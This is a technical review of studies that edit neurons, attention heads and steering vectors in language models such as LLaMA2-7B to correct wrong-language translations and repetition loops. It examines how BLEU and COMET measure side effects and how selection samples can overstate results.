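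The researchers also looked for side effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answers (lower is better) | 25.8 | 21.8 |
| XNLI accuracy | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| Sentiment accuracy | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a second model predicts a text, and the researchers treat a low value as a sign of fluency. Comparing perplexity before and after the edit is unreliable because the answers went from largely English to mostly other languages, and the second model may predict some languages better than others. Repetitive text also tends to have low perplexity.

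XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. The average loss was small, but accuracy changed a lot in some languages, falling from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian, and rising from 46% to 52% in Turkish. The sentiment scores were already close to 100%, so that test could detect little except serious damage. Nie and colleagues did not test translation, so the effect of this edit on BLEU and COMET is unknown.

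They appear to have chosen the neurons using the same benchmark prompts they used for scoring, since they describe no split. In a separate test, they chose the neurons using prompts from one of the benchmark's data sources and scored the model on prompts from another. For example, they might choose neurons using questions written by people and test them on machine-translated ones. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 74.3%, close to the main result, which suggests that the neurons are not tied to one set of questions.

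However, that test cannot cover Japanese, Korean or the other languages in which the edit did worst, because only Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish have prompts from more than one source. The starting figure of 39.9% also matches the unedited model's average over all 15 languages elsewhere in the paper, so the figures before and after the edit may cover different sets of languages. If they do, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

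## Can switching off neurons stop repetition?

Correcting the output language requires changing something the model does in every translation, but a repetition loop is a separate fault that starts partway through a text. If a few neurons sustain the loop, switching them off might stop it without affecting ordinary translations. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in LLaMA2-7B by looking for neurons whose activity favors repeating earlier output, which they call repetition neurons, and setting their activations to zero.

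### Finding the neurons

The method starts from training sentences on which the model got stuck. Wang and colleagues cut each faulty output into parts. For the looping translation of "The library closes at six on Fridays", the parts would be:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Normal text | Die Bibliothek schließt freitags |
| Repeating unit, first use | um sechs, |
| Repeating unit, first repeat | um sechs, |
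| Rest of the output | um sechs, um sechs, … |

A neuron that makes the repeat more likely may be sustaining the loop, or it may just help the model write "um sechs". To tell these apart, the researchers considered two probabilities:

P(repeat) = P("um sechs," | prompt + "Die Bibliothek schließt freitags um sechs,")

P(first use) = P("um sechs," | prompt + "Die Bibliothek schließt freitags")

They scored every neuron on both with integrated gradients, which for a single neuron gives the fall in probability when its activation drops to zero. Here are two invented neurons:

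| Neuron | P(repeat), neuron on → off | Score | P(first use), neuron on → off | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.90 → 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.35 | 0.25 |

Neuron A is the better choice to switch off. Neuron B has a higher score for the repeat, but it matters just as much for the correct first use, so switching it off could damage good translations.

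Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over all the looping outputs in a translation direction. They listed the 300 neurons that mattered most for the repeat and the 300 that mattered most for the first use, and discarded any neuron on both lists. They then selected the five remaining neurons with the highest scores for the repeat. The overlap filter is coarse, because a neuron that ranks 301st for the first use can still be selected.

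In a refined version, they kept only neurons that the procedure found in every direction, as they had done with attention heads. The five neurons they list are in layers 7, 8, 10, 15 and 16. German to English produced no loops on the training sentences, so the comparison presumably covered the other three directions. If those rankings had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been

352,256 × (300 / 352,256)³ ≈ 0.0002

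so five shared neurons cannot be a coincidence. They could still be neurons that respond to any repetition, including the kind a user wants.

### What switching them off did

The table shows the share of outputs that looped when the prompt contained one example, with the relative change in brackets.

| Direction | Unedited | Neurons chosen for that direction | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.41% | 1.02% (−27.7%) | 1.02% (−27.7%) |
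| English to Chinese | 1.46% | 1.40% (−4.1%) | 1.18% (−19.2%) |
| Chinese to English | 0.35% | 0.32% (−8.6%) | 0.26% (−25.7%) |
| German to English | 0.18% | No neurons found | 0.11% (−38.9%) |

BLEU changed by less than 1% in every case, and reported COMET changes were 0.3% or less. The edit therefore did little harm, but most loops remained. In English to German, it prevented about 13 of 47 looping translations. Even an edit that prevented every loop could not have raised BLEU much, because loops are rare. Leaving out every looping output in that direction would have raised BLEU only from 25.0 to 25.9.

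The published account is inconsistent in several places. Wang and colleagues describe editing five neurons, but their estimate of the computation required assumes 31. They do not explain the difference, so it is unclear how many neurons produced the results. For German to English, the main table gives the 38.9% reduction, but an appendix leaves the entry blank because there were no training loops to analyze. Wang and colleagues may have used the neurons shared by the other directions, which would make this a small test of transfer to a new direction. For English to Chinese, the main table gives a BLEU change of −0.23% for the shared neurons, but the appendix lists that figure under COMET and shows BLEU up by 0.01%.

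The study also lacks a comparison with switching off five random neurons. The nearest substitute is the edit that doubled five translation neurons, which left repetition unchanged in Chinese to English and increased it by 4% to 22% elsewhere. Because doubling neurons is a different intervention from switching them off, this is weak evidence of what switching off arbitrary neurons would do.

### Editing one output at a time

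Wang and colleagues also chose neurons separately for each looping translation. One version targeted the whole first repeat, which would be the second "um sechs," in the library example. The other targeted only the first token of that repeat. The table covers only looping outputs, so the repetition rate without edits is 100%.

| Direction | Loops removed, whole repeat | Loops removed, first token | BLEU: unedited, whole repeat, first token |
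|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 35% | 65% | 12.6, 10.3, 12.0 |
| English to Chinese | 32% | 64% | 2.1, 3.0, 5.9 |
| Chinese to English | 29% | 61% | 2.1, 2.7, 5.3 |
| German to English | 0% | 33% | 6.1, 3.3, 3.7 |

Targeting the first repeated token worked better in every direction. As in Nie and colleagues' tests on wrong-language answers, a single token can determine much of what follows.

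However, stopping the loop did not produce a good translation. English-to-Chinese outputs with no error scored 29.5 BLEU, five times the score of the outputs after the better edit. The edit lowered BLEU for translation both into and out of German. A model that stops repeating "um sechs" may still leave out the rest of the sentence or continue with something irrelevant.

The experiment also doesn't test a general fix, because the researchers chose the neurons using the same outputs they then tried to repair. In practice, the model would have to repeat itself before anyone could choose the neurons, and by then the software could simply forbid the repeated token and generate the ending again.

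Wang and colleagues had hoped to find a general set of repetition neurons, but this experiment made them doubt that one exists. They concluded that the method changes individual tokens, not whole stretches of faulty text, and that loops are linked to particular token patterns. After getting unstable results in the larger LLaMA2-13B, they added that repetition may be too complicated for this approach, and that the theory that a few neurons are responsible for a behavior may be too simple.

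### Repetition neurons in ordinary text

Working independently, Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for such neurons outside translation. They studied three small English models (Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B) and one Japanese model. For each, they collected 1,000 generated texts in which the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals. They then compared each neuron's activation in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began:

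Δ = (mean activation after) − (mean activation before)

If a neuron's average activation is 0.2 before the repetition starts and 1.5 after, its Δ is 1.3. The neurons with the highest Δ count as repetition neurons. They were most common in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle layers, and their activations kept rising as the repetition continued.

A neuron with a high Δ responds to repetition but may not cause it. To test whether these neurons do, the researchers took 100 new looping texts per model and set the neurons to zero from the point where each text began to repeat. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was a larger reduction than switching off random neurons produced. In one example, Gemma-2B was listing features of a home and kept repeating "The driveway?" With 600 neurons off, it wrote normal sentences instead. Hiraoka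 and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the repetition problem to these neurons and leave the rest unexplained.

They also ran the test in reverse, adding 1.0 to the neurons' activations in texts that had not looped. Some of these texts then looped, and the number increased as they raised more neurons. In one case, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then copied sentences from before the edit began, so the neurons seem to promote copying rather than the repetition of any particular word.

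Raising random neurons also produced many loops, although fewer. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable hidden states are another cause of repetition. Raising hundreds of neurons at once can push the hidden state far from any that occurred in training, which may also explain some of the loops from raising repetition neurons. With 500 of them raised, Gemma-2B's perplexity on ordinary text exceeded 100, so the edit had severely damaged its general ability to predict text.

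Switching off the Japanese model's repetition neurons made it much worse at predicting English text, while the same edit made the English models only moderately worse. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that repetition neurons may therefore be specific to a language. The evidence is weak because the comparison changes the model as well as the language.

### Copying that a model needs

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that repetition has identifiable internal causes, but it makes it look less likely that switching off a few neurons would stop repetition in general. One reason is that models need to copy. For example, induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it, help a model follow the examples in a prompt but also contribute to loops.

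In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) examined this trade-off by switching off 250 repetition neurons at a time at different depths of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Switching off neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition in open-ended text by up to 40%, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to recognize patterns from examples and lowered BLEU on translations into English by 3.6 to 12.0 points. Switching off the same number in the middle layers still reduced repetition in open-ended text, and changed BLEU by between −0.8 and +0.2 points. The five shared neurons in LLaMA2-7B are all in the first 17 of its 32 layers, which fits their small effect on BLEU.

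Doan and colleagues conclude that switching off middle-layer neurons reduces repetition in translation and does little harm. Their results support the claim of little harm but not the claim of less repetition, because they counted loops only in open-ended text. For translations, they report the share of word pairs that are distinct. This share should rise when a model repeats itself less, but it fell slightly in every setting.

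Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, also found that wanted and unwanted copying overlap, in this case in sparse autoencoder features. They compared each feature's activation at a token's first and last occurrence in a loop, which reduces the influence of the token itself. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the features with the largest increases reduced repetition, and amplifying them caused it. But the same features were also highly active when the model repeated a question on request or copied the options in a multiple-choice test. A translator also needs to be able to repeat text, for instance to preserve a song's refrain.

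For this reason, the researchers amplified these features instead of training the model to suppress them. This deliberately produced looping answers, which they used as bad examples in reinforcement learning. In three Qwen3 models, this training reduced loops on held-out prompts much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. BLEU scores on FLORES changed by −0.1 to +2.6 points from their values before the training. The features were thus more useful for creating training data than for permanently suppressing loops.

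Loops may also have more than one cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared loops that began after ordinary text with loops induced by putting a passage in the prompt twice. The repeated words were the same in both. In Pythia-1.4B, two attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop, but others were important in only one. The model's confidence was high from the start in loops after ordinary text, but began low and rose sharply in induced loops. Switching off neurons found in one kind of loop might therefore do little to stop the other, and it is unclear which kind looping translations resemble.

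### Why a vector that corrects the language can cause loops

Wang and colleagues' 32-head translation vector added about 230 looping translations from English to German, compared with the about 13 that switching off neurons removed. They do not report combining the two edits, so it is unknown whether the neuron edit would have offset any of this increase.

There is good evidence that strong steering can cause loops whatever the vector is for. Sterz and colleagues had to reject some strengths because the model repeated a single word, and Hiraoka and Inui caused loops by increasing the activation of random neurons. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) amplified sparse autoencoder features in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and scored the repetition in its answers from 0 to 1. On questions that asked for lists, repetition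 features raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62, while randomly chosen control features raised it only to 0.29. The controls were drawn from features that had already caused little repetition (a score below 0.4) when amplified separately, so their low score does not contradict the earlier findings or show that random disturbances are harmless.

A loop can also strengthen itself. Mahaut and Franzon found that the probability of the next repeated token rose with each cycle in both of their conditions, so a vector might need to cause only the first repeat.

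We can only guess what would cause that first repeat. The vector may be too strong and disturb the hidden state, or it may keep the model translating past the end of the sentence. It may also carry a signal to copy, since its heads were selected for their effect in prompts that repeat the same layout ten times. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one account of repetition in which induction heads come to dominate the output and suppress the contribution of other heads. If some of the 32 heads are induction heads, the vector might push the model toward this behavior. However, the vector is a fixed average, so it cannot specify which earlier words to copy and could only encourage copying in general.

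Each explanation can be tested in a different way, but Wang and colleagues report none of these tests. If the vector is too strong, a weaker one should cause fewer loops. If the model fails to stop, most loops should begin after a complete translation, and removing the vector at that point should prevent them. If the vector promotes copying, it should raise the activity of repetition neurons before any phrase repeats.

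## What do BLEU and COMET show about side effects, and what do they miss?

Most of the evidence on the side effects of these edits is a single BLEU or COMET score for a whole test set. An edit raises that score by correcting outputs in the wrong language and lowers it by making other translations worse, so the score shows only the net effect. A vector that repaired a hundred translations and spoiled fifty could leave the score unchanged or even raise it.

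### Separating repair from damage

Wang and colleagues scored the unedited model's faulty and error-free outputs separately, which makes a rough separation possible.

| Direction | Error and prompt | Share with the error | BLEU, all outputs | BLEU, outputs with the error | BLEU, error-free outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Wrong language, zero-shot | 45.2% | 12.61 | 1.65 | 21.86 |
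| English to Chinese | Wrong language, zero-shot | 32.7% | 16.34 | 3.13 | 25.29 |
| Chinese to English | Wrong language, zero-shot | 4.9% | 17.13 | 8.77 | 17.60 |
| German to English | Wrong language, zero-shot | 2.2% | 35.34 | 23.23 | 35.66 |
| English to German | Repetition, one-shot | 1.4% | 24.97 | 12.64 | 25.86 |
| English to Chinese | Repetition, one-shot | 1.5% | 27.78 | 2.08 | 29.47 |
| Chinese to English | Repetition, one-shot | 0.4% | 18.87 | 2.13 | 19.06 |
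| German to English | Repetition, one-shot | 0.2% | 36.54 | 6.10 | 36.71 |

The twelve wrong-language outputs from German-to-English translation scored 23, which is suspiciously high. German text shares little with an English reference except names and numbers, so the language identifier may have misclassified some English outputs.

If BLEU were a plain average over outputs, the score for the whole set would be

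B(all) = (1 − L) × B(right) + L × B(wrong)

where L is the language mismatch ratio. For English to German this gives 0.548 × 21.86 + 0.452 × 1.65 ≈ 12.7, very close to the actual 12.6. It is also within 0.1 in both directions into English. In English to Chinese it gives 18.0, which is 1.7 too high.

The same formula can estimate what a harmless edit would have scored. The estimate assumes that outputs already in the right language kept their score, repaired outputs scored just as well, and outputs still in the wrong language scored as badly as before. The next table compares this estimate with the actual result for MTV-I-D, the vector divided among twelve shared heads.

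| Direction | Unedited | Estimate for a harmless edit | Actual score with MTV-I-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 12.6 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| English to Chinese | 16.3 | 23.1 | 20.4 |
| Chinese to English | 17.1 | 17.4 | 14.7 |
| German to English | 35.3 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

English to German shows no sign of damage, since the edited model scored higher than the estimate.

The English to Chinese result is less reassuring. About 90% of the outputs are now in Chinese, but the score is 2.7 points below the estimate, or perhaps only one point below if the formula overestimates here too. Either the edit harmed translations that were already in Chinese, or the repaired outputs are poor. If the edit didn't harm the existing Chinese translations, the repaired outputs would have to average about 13 BLEU, roughly half the score of the others. Difficult source sentences probably don't explain such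 a low score, because the unedited model reached 27.8 on the same test sentences when the prompt included an example.

In Chinese to English, the edit must have lowered the scores of translations that were already in English. Before the edit, these made up 95% of the outputs and scored 17.6. Had they kept that score, the overall score would have been about 16.7 even if every other output had dropped to zero, which is two points above the actual result. For German to English, the numbers are too close to tell whether the same thing happened.

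These estimates are limited because BLEU pools its counts, which gives long outputs more weight than short ones, and because the error-free outputs may come from easier sentences. The mismatch ratio also shows only net changes. In English to German, wrong-language outputs fell from 252 to 35, but the edit could have repaired 217 and broken none, or repaired 227 and broken 10.

A paired comparison would settle most of this. It would sort the test sentences by the language of the output before and after the edit, and score each group separately against the same references:

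| Before the edit | After the edit | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Right language | Right language | Whether good translations got worse |
| Wrong language | Right language | How good the repaired translations are |
| Right language | Wrong language | How many new errors the edit caused |
| Wrong language | Wrong language | How many errors it failed to correct |

The first group matters most for side effects, because a change in its score cannot come from correcting the language. Recalculating the change on random resamples of the sentences would show how much of it could be due to chance. The paper does not include this comparison, but Wang and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could run it.

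### When BLEU falls and COMET does not

Wang and colleagues describe COMET as "highly aligned" with BLEU and leave it out of their main results table, but their appendix shows an exception in the translation direction that the edit harmed most. The table gives the changes under MTV-I-D in points, with COMET rescaled to 0–100 and the published percentages in brackets.

| Direction | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
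|---|---|---|
| English to German | +9.7 (+76.8%) | +9.8 (+16.0%) |
| English to Chinese | +4.0 (+24.6%) | +5.8 (+8.8%) |
| Chinese to English | −2.4 (−14.1%) | +0.3 (+0.4%) |
| German to English | −0.2 (−0.5%) | −0.2 (−0.2%) |

The percentages are misleading because they depend on the starting score. In English to German, both metrics rose by almost ten points, but that is a 77% increase for BLEU and a 16% increase for COMET. Percentages make changes in COMET look especially small because even useless output scores well above zero. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen et al., 2024) reports average COMET scores between 33 and 43 for fluent but unrelated sentences used in place of translations.

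Chinese to English is the direction where the metrics disagree, and the gap is larger with MTV-I, an earlier version of the edit that adds the whole vector at one layer. With MTV-I, BLEU fell by 3.6 points and COMET did not change. This may be because the edited model chose different words with the same meaning, which BLEU penalizes and COMET mostly does not. The same may have happened in the earlier test of function vectors on sentences.

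In the average COMET score, gains from corrected outputs may also have offset small losses in the others. MTV-I-D corrected the language of about 2.6% of the Chinese-to-English outputs. If each correction raised an output's COMET score by 20 to 30 points, the average would rise by 0.5 to 0.8. It actually rose by 0.3, so the other outputs' scores would have fallen slightly on average.

A third possibility is that the outputs became longer. In a timing test by Wang and colleagues on 1,000 Chinese-to-English cases, the unedited model took 0.037 seconds per token and 1.62 seconds per case, which implies about 44 tokens per case. With MTV-I-D, the times were 0.042 and 2.22 seconds, which implies about 53 tokens, a fifth more. If the extra tokens matched nothing in the references, they would lower BLEU by about a sixth, close to the 14% fall. This is only an estimate from rounded timings, and counting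 the tokens directly would test it.

A few loops could account for the extra length. If 2.5% of outputs ran to the 400-token limit, they would add about nine tokens to the average. Loops also lower BLEU disproportionately. If the reference is "The library closes at six on Fridays" and a candidate matches it exactly but then adds "on Fridays" twenty more times, the score drops from 100 to 11.8. BLEU counts a repeated word only as often as it occurs in the reference, so only 7 of 47 words match, along with 6 of 46 pairs, 5 of 45 triples and 4 of 44 four-word sequences.

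BLEU is a pooled score, so those forty surplus words also count against every other translation in the set. In the one-shot results for English to Chinese, only 1.5% of outputs were loops, but leaving them out raised BLEU by 1.7 points. If BLEU were a plain average, the gain would have been 0.4 points. COMET scores each output separately and then averages the scores, so a loop can affect only its own share of the total. Zouhar and colleagues examined nine pitfalls of COMET but did not test looping output, so their results do not show how heavily COMET penalizes a translation that is correct until it starts repeating.

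Neither overall score can show whether the fall in BLEU comes from surplus text or from worse translations.

### How large a difference matters

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) examined how big a score difference has to be before people agree on which system is better. It compared metric scores with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. When two systems differed by 2.34 BLEU points or 0.56 COMET points, the metric matched the human preference about 80% of the time.

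By this standard, the loss of 2.4 BLEU in Chinese to English is probably real, while the gain of 0.3 COMET is weak evidence, since a difference that small matches human judgments only about two times in three. A two-point BLEU gain matched human judgments about 90% of the time between successive versions of one system, but only about 55% of the time between unrelated systems. An edited model is closer to a new version than to an unrelated system, which makes the BLEU loss harder to dismiss. However, few of the systems in the data were language models, whose errors may affect the metrics differently.

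The same figures show that a small percentage drop in COMET can matter. The original 32-head vector lowered COMET in Chinese to English translation by 1.84%, or 1.3 points, and differences of that size matched human preferences more than 90% of the time.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They looked for the score difference that gives 80% confidence that human ratings also differ significantly, and compared it with the smaller difference at which the metric's own result is likely to be statistically significant.

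| Metric | Likely significant in human ratings | Likely significant on the metric alone |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| spBLEU | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| COMET | 1.7 | 0.41 |

spBLEU is a version of BLEU that compares fragments of words. Wang and colleagues' appendix names it as their metric, although it also mentions SacreBLEU, a program that can compute either version. By the spBLEU standard, the gain in English to German is clear, the gain in English to Chinese is right at the threshold, and the loss in Chinese to English falls short of it. Switching off the repetition neurons changed BLEU by less than 0.3 points in every direction, too little to show either harm or benefit.

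### How the metrics score the wrong language

COMET does not require a translation to be in the same language as the reference. Zouhar and colleagues took one system's translations of the same English sentences into three languages and scored each as if it were a translation into one of the other two languages. They used the same version of COMET as Wang and colleagues, and the scores are again out of 100.

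| Output | Scored as Russian | Scored as Ukrainian | Scored as Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian translation | 85.3 | 80.7 | 65.5 |
| Ukrainian translation | 79.7 | 83.2 | 64.4 |
| Chinese translation | 53.6 | 54.0 | 86.2 |
| Unrelated sentence in the right language | 46.3 | 47.2 | 43.5 |
| Empty line | 31.6 | 32.9 | 39.1 |

A set of Russian translations scored only 2.5 points lower than proper Ukrainian ones. Even between distant languages, a translation in the wrong language scored higher than an unrelated sentence in the right one. LLaMA2-7B's COMET score for English to Chinese was 65.7, about what a good Russian translation of every sentence would have scored. This comparison is approximate because scores can differ by several points between versions of the COMET software.

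COMET can therefore understate how much an edit has improved the output. The score might even fall when a good Russian translation becomes a mediocre Ukrainian one, although only the Ukrainian one is useful to a reader of Ukrainian.

Lavie and colleagues found the same weakness in the output of newer systems. Some systems translated into standard Arabic instead of the requested Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The organizers tested how well each metric identified catastrophic translations, those a human had rated below 10 out of 100. Their measure, F1, is high only if a metric flags most of the catastrophic translations and few others.

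| Method | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| COMET | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Control that reads only the source sentence | 76% | 18% | 8% |

COMET's 79% in Egyptian Arabic is barely better than the control, which guesses without using the translation. BLEU did worse than COMET in Serbian. Zouhar and colleagues recommend BLEU or a similar metric as a check on COMET, but these results suggest that BLEU cannot reliably identify individual failures.

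The problem is worse for metrics that do not use a reference. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used such metrics to choose the best of up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Of the 198 translations into Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Tuning the strength of a steering vector to get the best reference-free score could likewise select a setting that produces fluent text in the wrong language.

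Kanojia and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a penalty from each candidate's score:

new score = score − 3 × p, if the identifier detects the wrong language

Here p is the identifier's confidence, and the scores are standardized within each document. The penalty removed all 154 cases, including nine correct Indonesian translations that the identifier had mistaken for Malay.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) instead multiplies each score by the identifier's confidence that the output is in the target language. This raised the correlation with human ratings for every reference-free metric in its comparison, including COMET-Kiwi, which rose from 0.35 to 0.40. Most neural metrics that use a reference also improved, though some got slightly worse.

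Both adjustments are useful for ranking systems but less suitable for studying an edit's side effects, because they again combine language and quality in one number. An edit that corrected the language of many outputs would raise the score a lot, which could hide damage to the others. Results are more informative when the mismatch ratio, the repetition ratio and the quality of the outputs in the right language are reported separately.

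### Effects on other abilities

An edit that stays on for every prompt could affect tasks other than translation. Wang and colleagues checked this with five multiple-choice tests. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro cover many school and professional subjects, and CMMLU is a similar test in Chinese. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

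| Test | LLaMA2-7B | With MTV-I-D | With repetition neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.9% | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.6% | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| CMMLU | 32.7% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 39.0% | 38.8% | 39.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% |

No score fell by more than 0.15 percentage points, and MTV-I-D raised two scores by about a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edit may have improved the model's understanding of language, but they did not test this.

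The results are good evidence that the edits did not severely damage the model, but multiple-choice tests can't show whether it switches languages halfway through a reply or gets stuck in a loop. All the tests except TruthfulQA also put five examples in the prompt, which could make the model's behavior more stable. On CMMLU, the unedited model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

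MTV-I-D also has only one row of results, although its vector differs for each translation direction. A vector for translating into German might affect an English conversation differently from one for translating into English. Asking the model open-ended questions in several languages and counting wrong-language replies and loops would be a more demanding test.

### Limiting damage when choosing the edit

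The researchers chose the edits to LLaMA2-7B for their connection to translation or repetition and measured the damage afterwards. Two methods from 2026 set a limit on damage as part of choosing the edits.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, give every neuron its own scaling factor α, where 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. They choose the factors using two measurements:

- The benefit g is the rate at which scaling the neuron up raises the log probability of desired words. For undesired words, the sign is reversed.
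- The cost F reflects how strongly scaling the neuron changes the model's predictions on general text. The researchers estimate it from continuations of Wikipedia passages, and add a constant so that no neuron appears free to change.

The method then looks for the changes Δ = α − 1 that give the most benefit within a budget ε:

maximize g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + …

subject to ½(F₁Δ₁² + F₂Δ₂² + …) ≤ ε

The cost term approximates the KL divergence between the original and edited model's predictions. The solution for neuron j is

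αⱼ = 1 + c × gⱼ / Fⱼ, where c = √(2ε / (g₁²/F₁ + g₂²/F₂ + …))

Suppose two neurons have the same benefit, 0.4, but costs of 1 and 4. With a budget of 0.1, c is 1, so the factors are 1.4 and 1.1. The second neuron, which matters more for general text, changes only a quarter as much as the first.

In most of their tests, Wu and colleagues also kept every factor between 0.25 and 1.75. Wang and colleagues doubled some neuron activations and set others to zero, and both edits would fall outside that range.

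In Qwen3-4B, CANS cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 15.5% to 1.75%, while average accuracy on three tests of general ability fell by 1.1 points. In Llama-3, a simpler version that scaled selected neurons uniformly gave similar control over harmful answers, but general ability fell by 8.6 points, compared with 3.6 for CANS. The budget did not prevent damage entirely, but it probably explains part of why CANS lost less. The two versions also differ in how many neurons they change.

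*Steer2Edit* takes an existing steering vector and converts it into small changes to the weights of individual attention heads and neurons. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, first calculate the cosine similarity g between the vector and each component's average output. They then set the strength of each change to

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / s

where t is a threshold and s controls the overall size. With t and s both at 0.2, components with similarities of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 get strengths of 1.5, 0 and −0.5. The method thus strengthens components that push in the desired direction, weakens those that oppose it, and leaves weakly related ones alone.

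Sun and colleagues report that, at the same level of general performance, their method does 17.2% better than the strongest ordinary steering method on safety and 9.8% better on truthfulness. But their method limits the number and size of edits, so a small edit to an important component could still do a lot of harm. CANS instead estimates how much the model's predictions will change.

Neither team tested translation or the choice of output language. CANS looks easier to adapt because its two measurements correspond to repair and damage. The desired words could be the first words of translations in the right language, and translations the model already gets right could replace the general text. This replacement would be essential, because a budget based on English Wikipedia passages would do little to protect a model's German.

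## Do the fixes hold on new text, prompts and models?

The text that researchers use to choose an edit affects both how much damage the edit does and how much it appears to help. Researchers compute a steering vector from averages over particular sentences, and they also choose which heads to include, where to add the vector and how strongly. Each of these steps can suit the sentences used for it and fail on others. A fair test needs held-out data, meaning data not used in any of these steps.

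### How an edit can fit its selection sample

Wang and colleagues' methods rank 1,024 heads or about 352,000 neurons by their average scores. With so many candidates, a neuron with no real effect can reach the top by luck, and its apparent effect will disappear on new text. This risk is highest for repetition neurons, because the method can identify them only from looping outputs, which are rare.

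Searching over layers and strengths is more likely to produce a good score by luck. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 combinations, for each behavior they steered. In their multiple-choice tests, they built each vector from 300 examples, chose the combination on 50 others and reported accuracy on a further 50. The separate test questions are needed because the best score on the tuning questions is partly luck. If steering did nothing and the true accuracy was 50% at every setting, a score on 50 questions would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the highest of 110 independent scores would average about 68%. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, but reporting the best score from the tuning questions would still overstate the effect.

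The number of heads is one more setting to search. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried eight head counts, eight strengths and every layer, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. They kept the best score on the same 50 word pairs they used for testing.

How well a steering vector works also depends on which hidden states it is built from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of collecting hidden states for the same behaviors. Average success ranged from 19.8% for vectors built from states averaged over finished answers to 47.6% for vectors built from the state just before the model starts to answer. Both figures are the best results over a grid of layers and strengths, so they are probably optimistic.

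### Three years of WMT sentences

Wang and colleagues identified heads and neurons using WMT 2022 and tested them on WMT 2023, so the components had to work on text from a later year. The example sentence pairs in their prompts came from WMT 2021. *Translation Heads* made a similar separation with the two portions of FLORES-200, and Nie and colleagues tested some of their neurons on prompts from other sources.

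However, the paper uses the 2023 sentences for both "testing and validation" and names no other validation set. Validation usually means trying out settings before the final test, so the researchers may have adjusted some settings after seeing scores on these sentences. The choices of layer 11 and 32 heads have an outside justification, but the paper gives no reason for keeping the top 100 heads, the top 300 neurons or the final five.

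Wang and colleagues report that they also designed the shared-head vectors after seeing what the 32-head vector did to the 2023 sentences, then scored the new versions on those same sentences. Choosing the best of three versions could easily explain a difference of a few sentences between versions, but it cannot explain a fall from 252 wrong-language outputs to 35.

### Loops that the training text did not contain

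A sample used to select neurons can miss an error entirely, as happened in German-to-English translation. Wang and colleagues paired each of 1,984 sentences from 2022 with five different examples, which gave 9,920 one-shot outputs. None of them looped, so this sample could not be used to find repetition neurons for that direction. On the 2023 sentences, about five of 2,745 outputs looped. At that rate, about 18 of the 2022 outputs would have looped.

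The two years may really differ, but the 2023 test also used each sentence five times, so one awkward sentence could have caused all five loops. If one sentence in 549 were awkward in this way, a set of 1,984 sentences would contain none about 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests on old or small data can miss an error.

The main results table reports a 38.9% reduction in German-to-English loops, but two appendix tables leave this result blank because, according to their captions, it equals the unedited model's. Even if the reduction is real and comes from neurons found in the other translation directions, it is a drop from five faulty outputs to three.

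The main table also lists a 0.74% rise in BLEU for this edit, which would take the score from 36.5 to 36.8, but leaving out every looping output raises it only to 36.7. Removing two loops cannot produce that gain, so either the edit changed other translations too or the figure is wrong.

### How uncertain the percentages are

A simple interval shows how little a percentage based on five errors can tell. If b outputs have an error before the edit and a outputs have it afterwards, then

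ratio = a / b

95% interval = from ratio / k to ratio × k, where k = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

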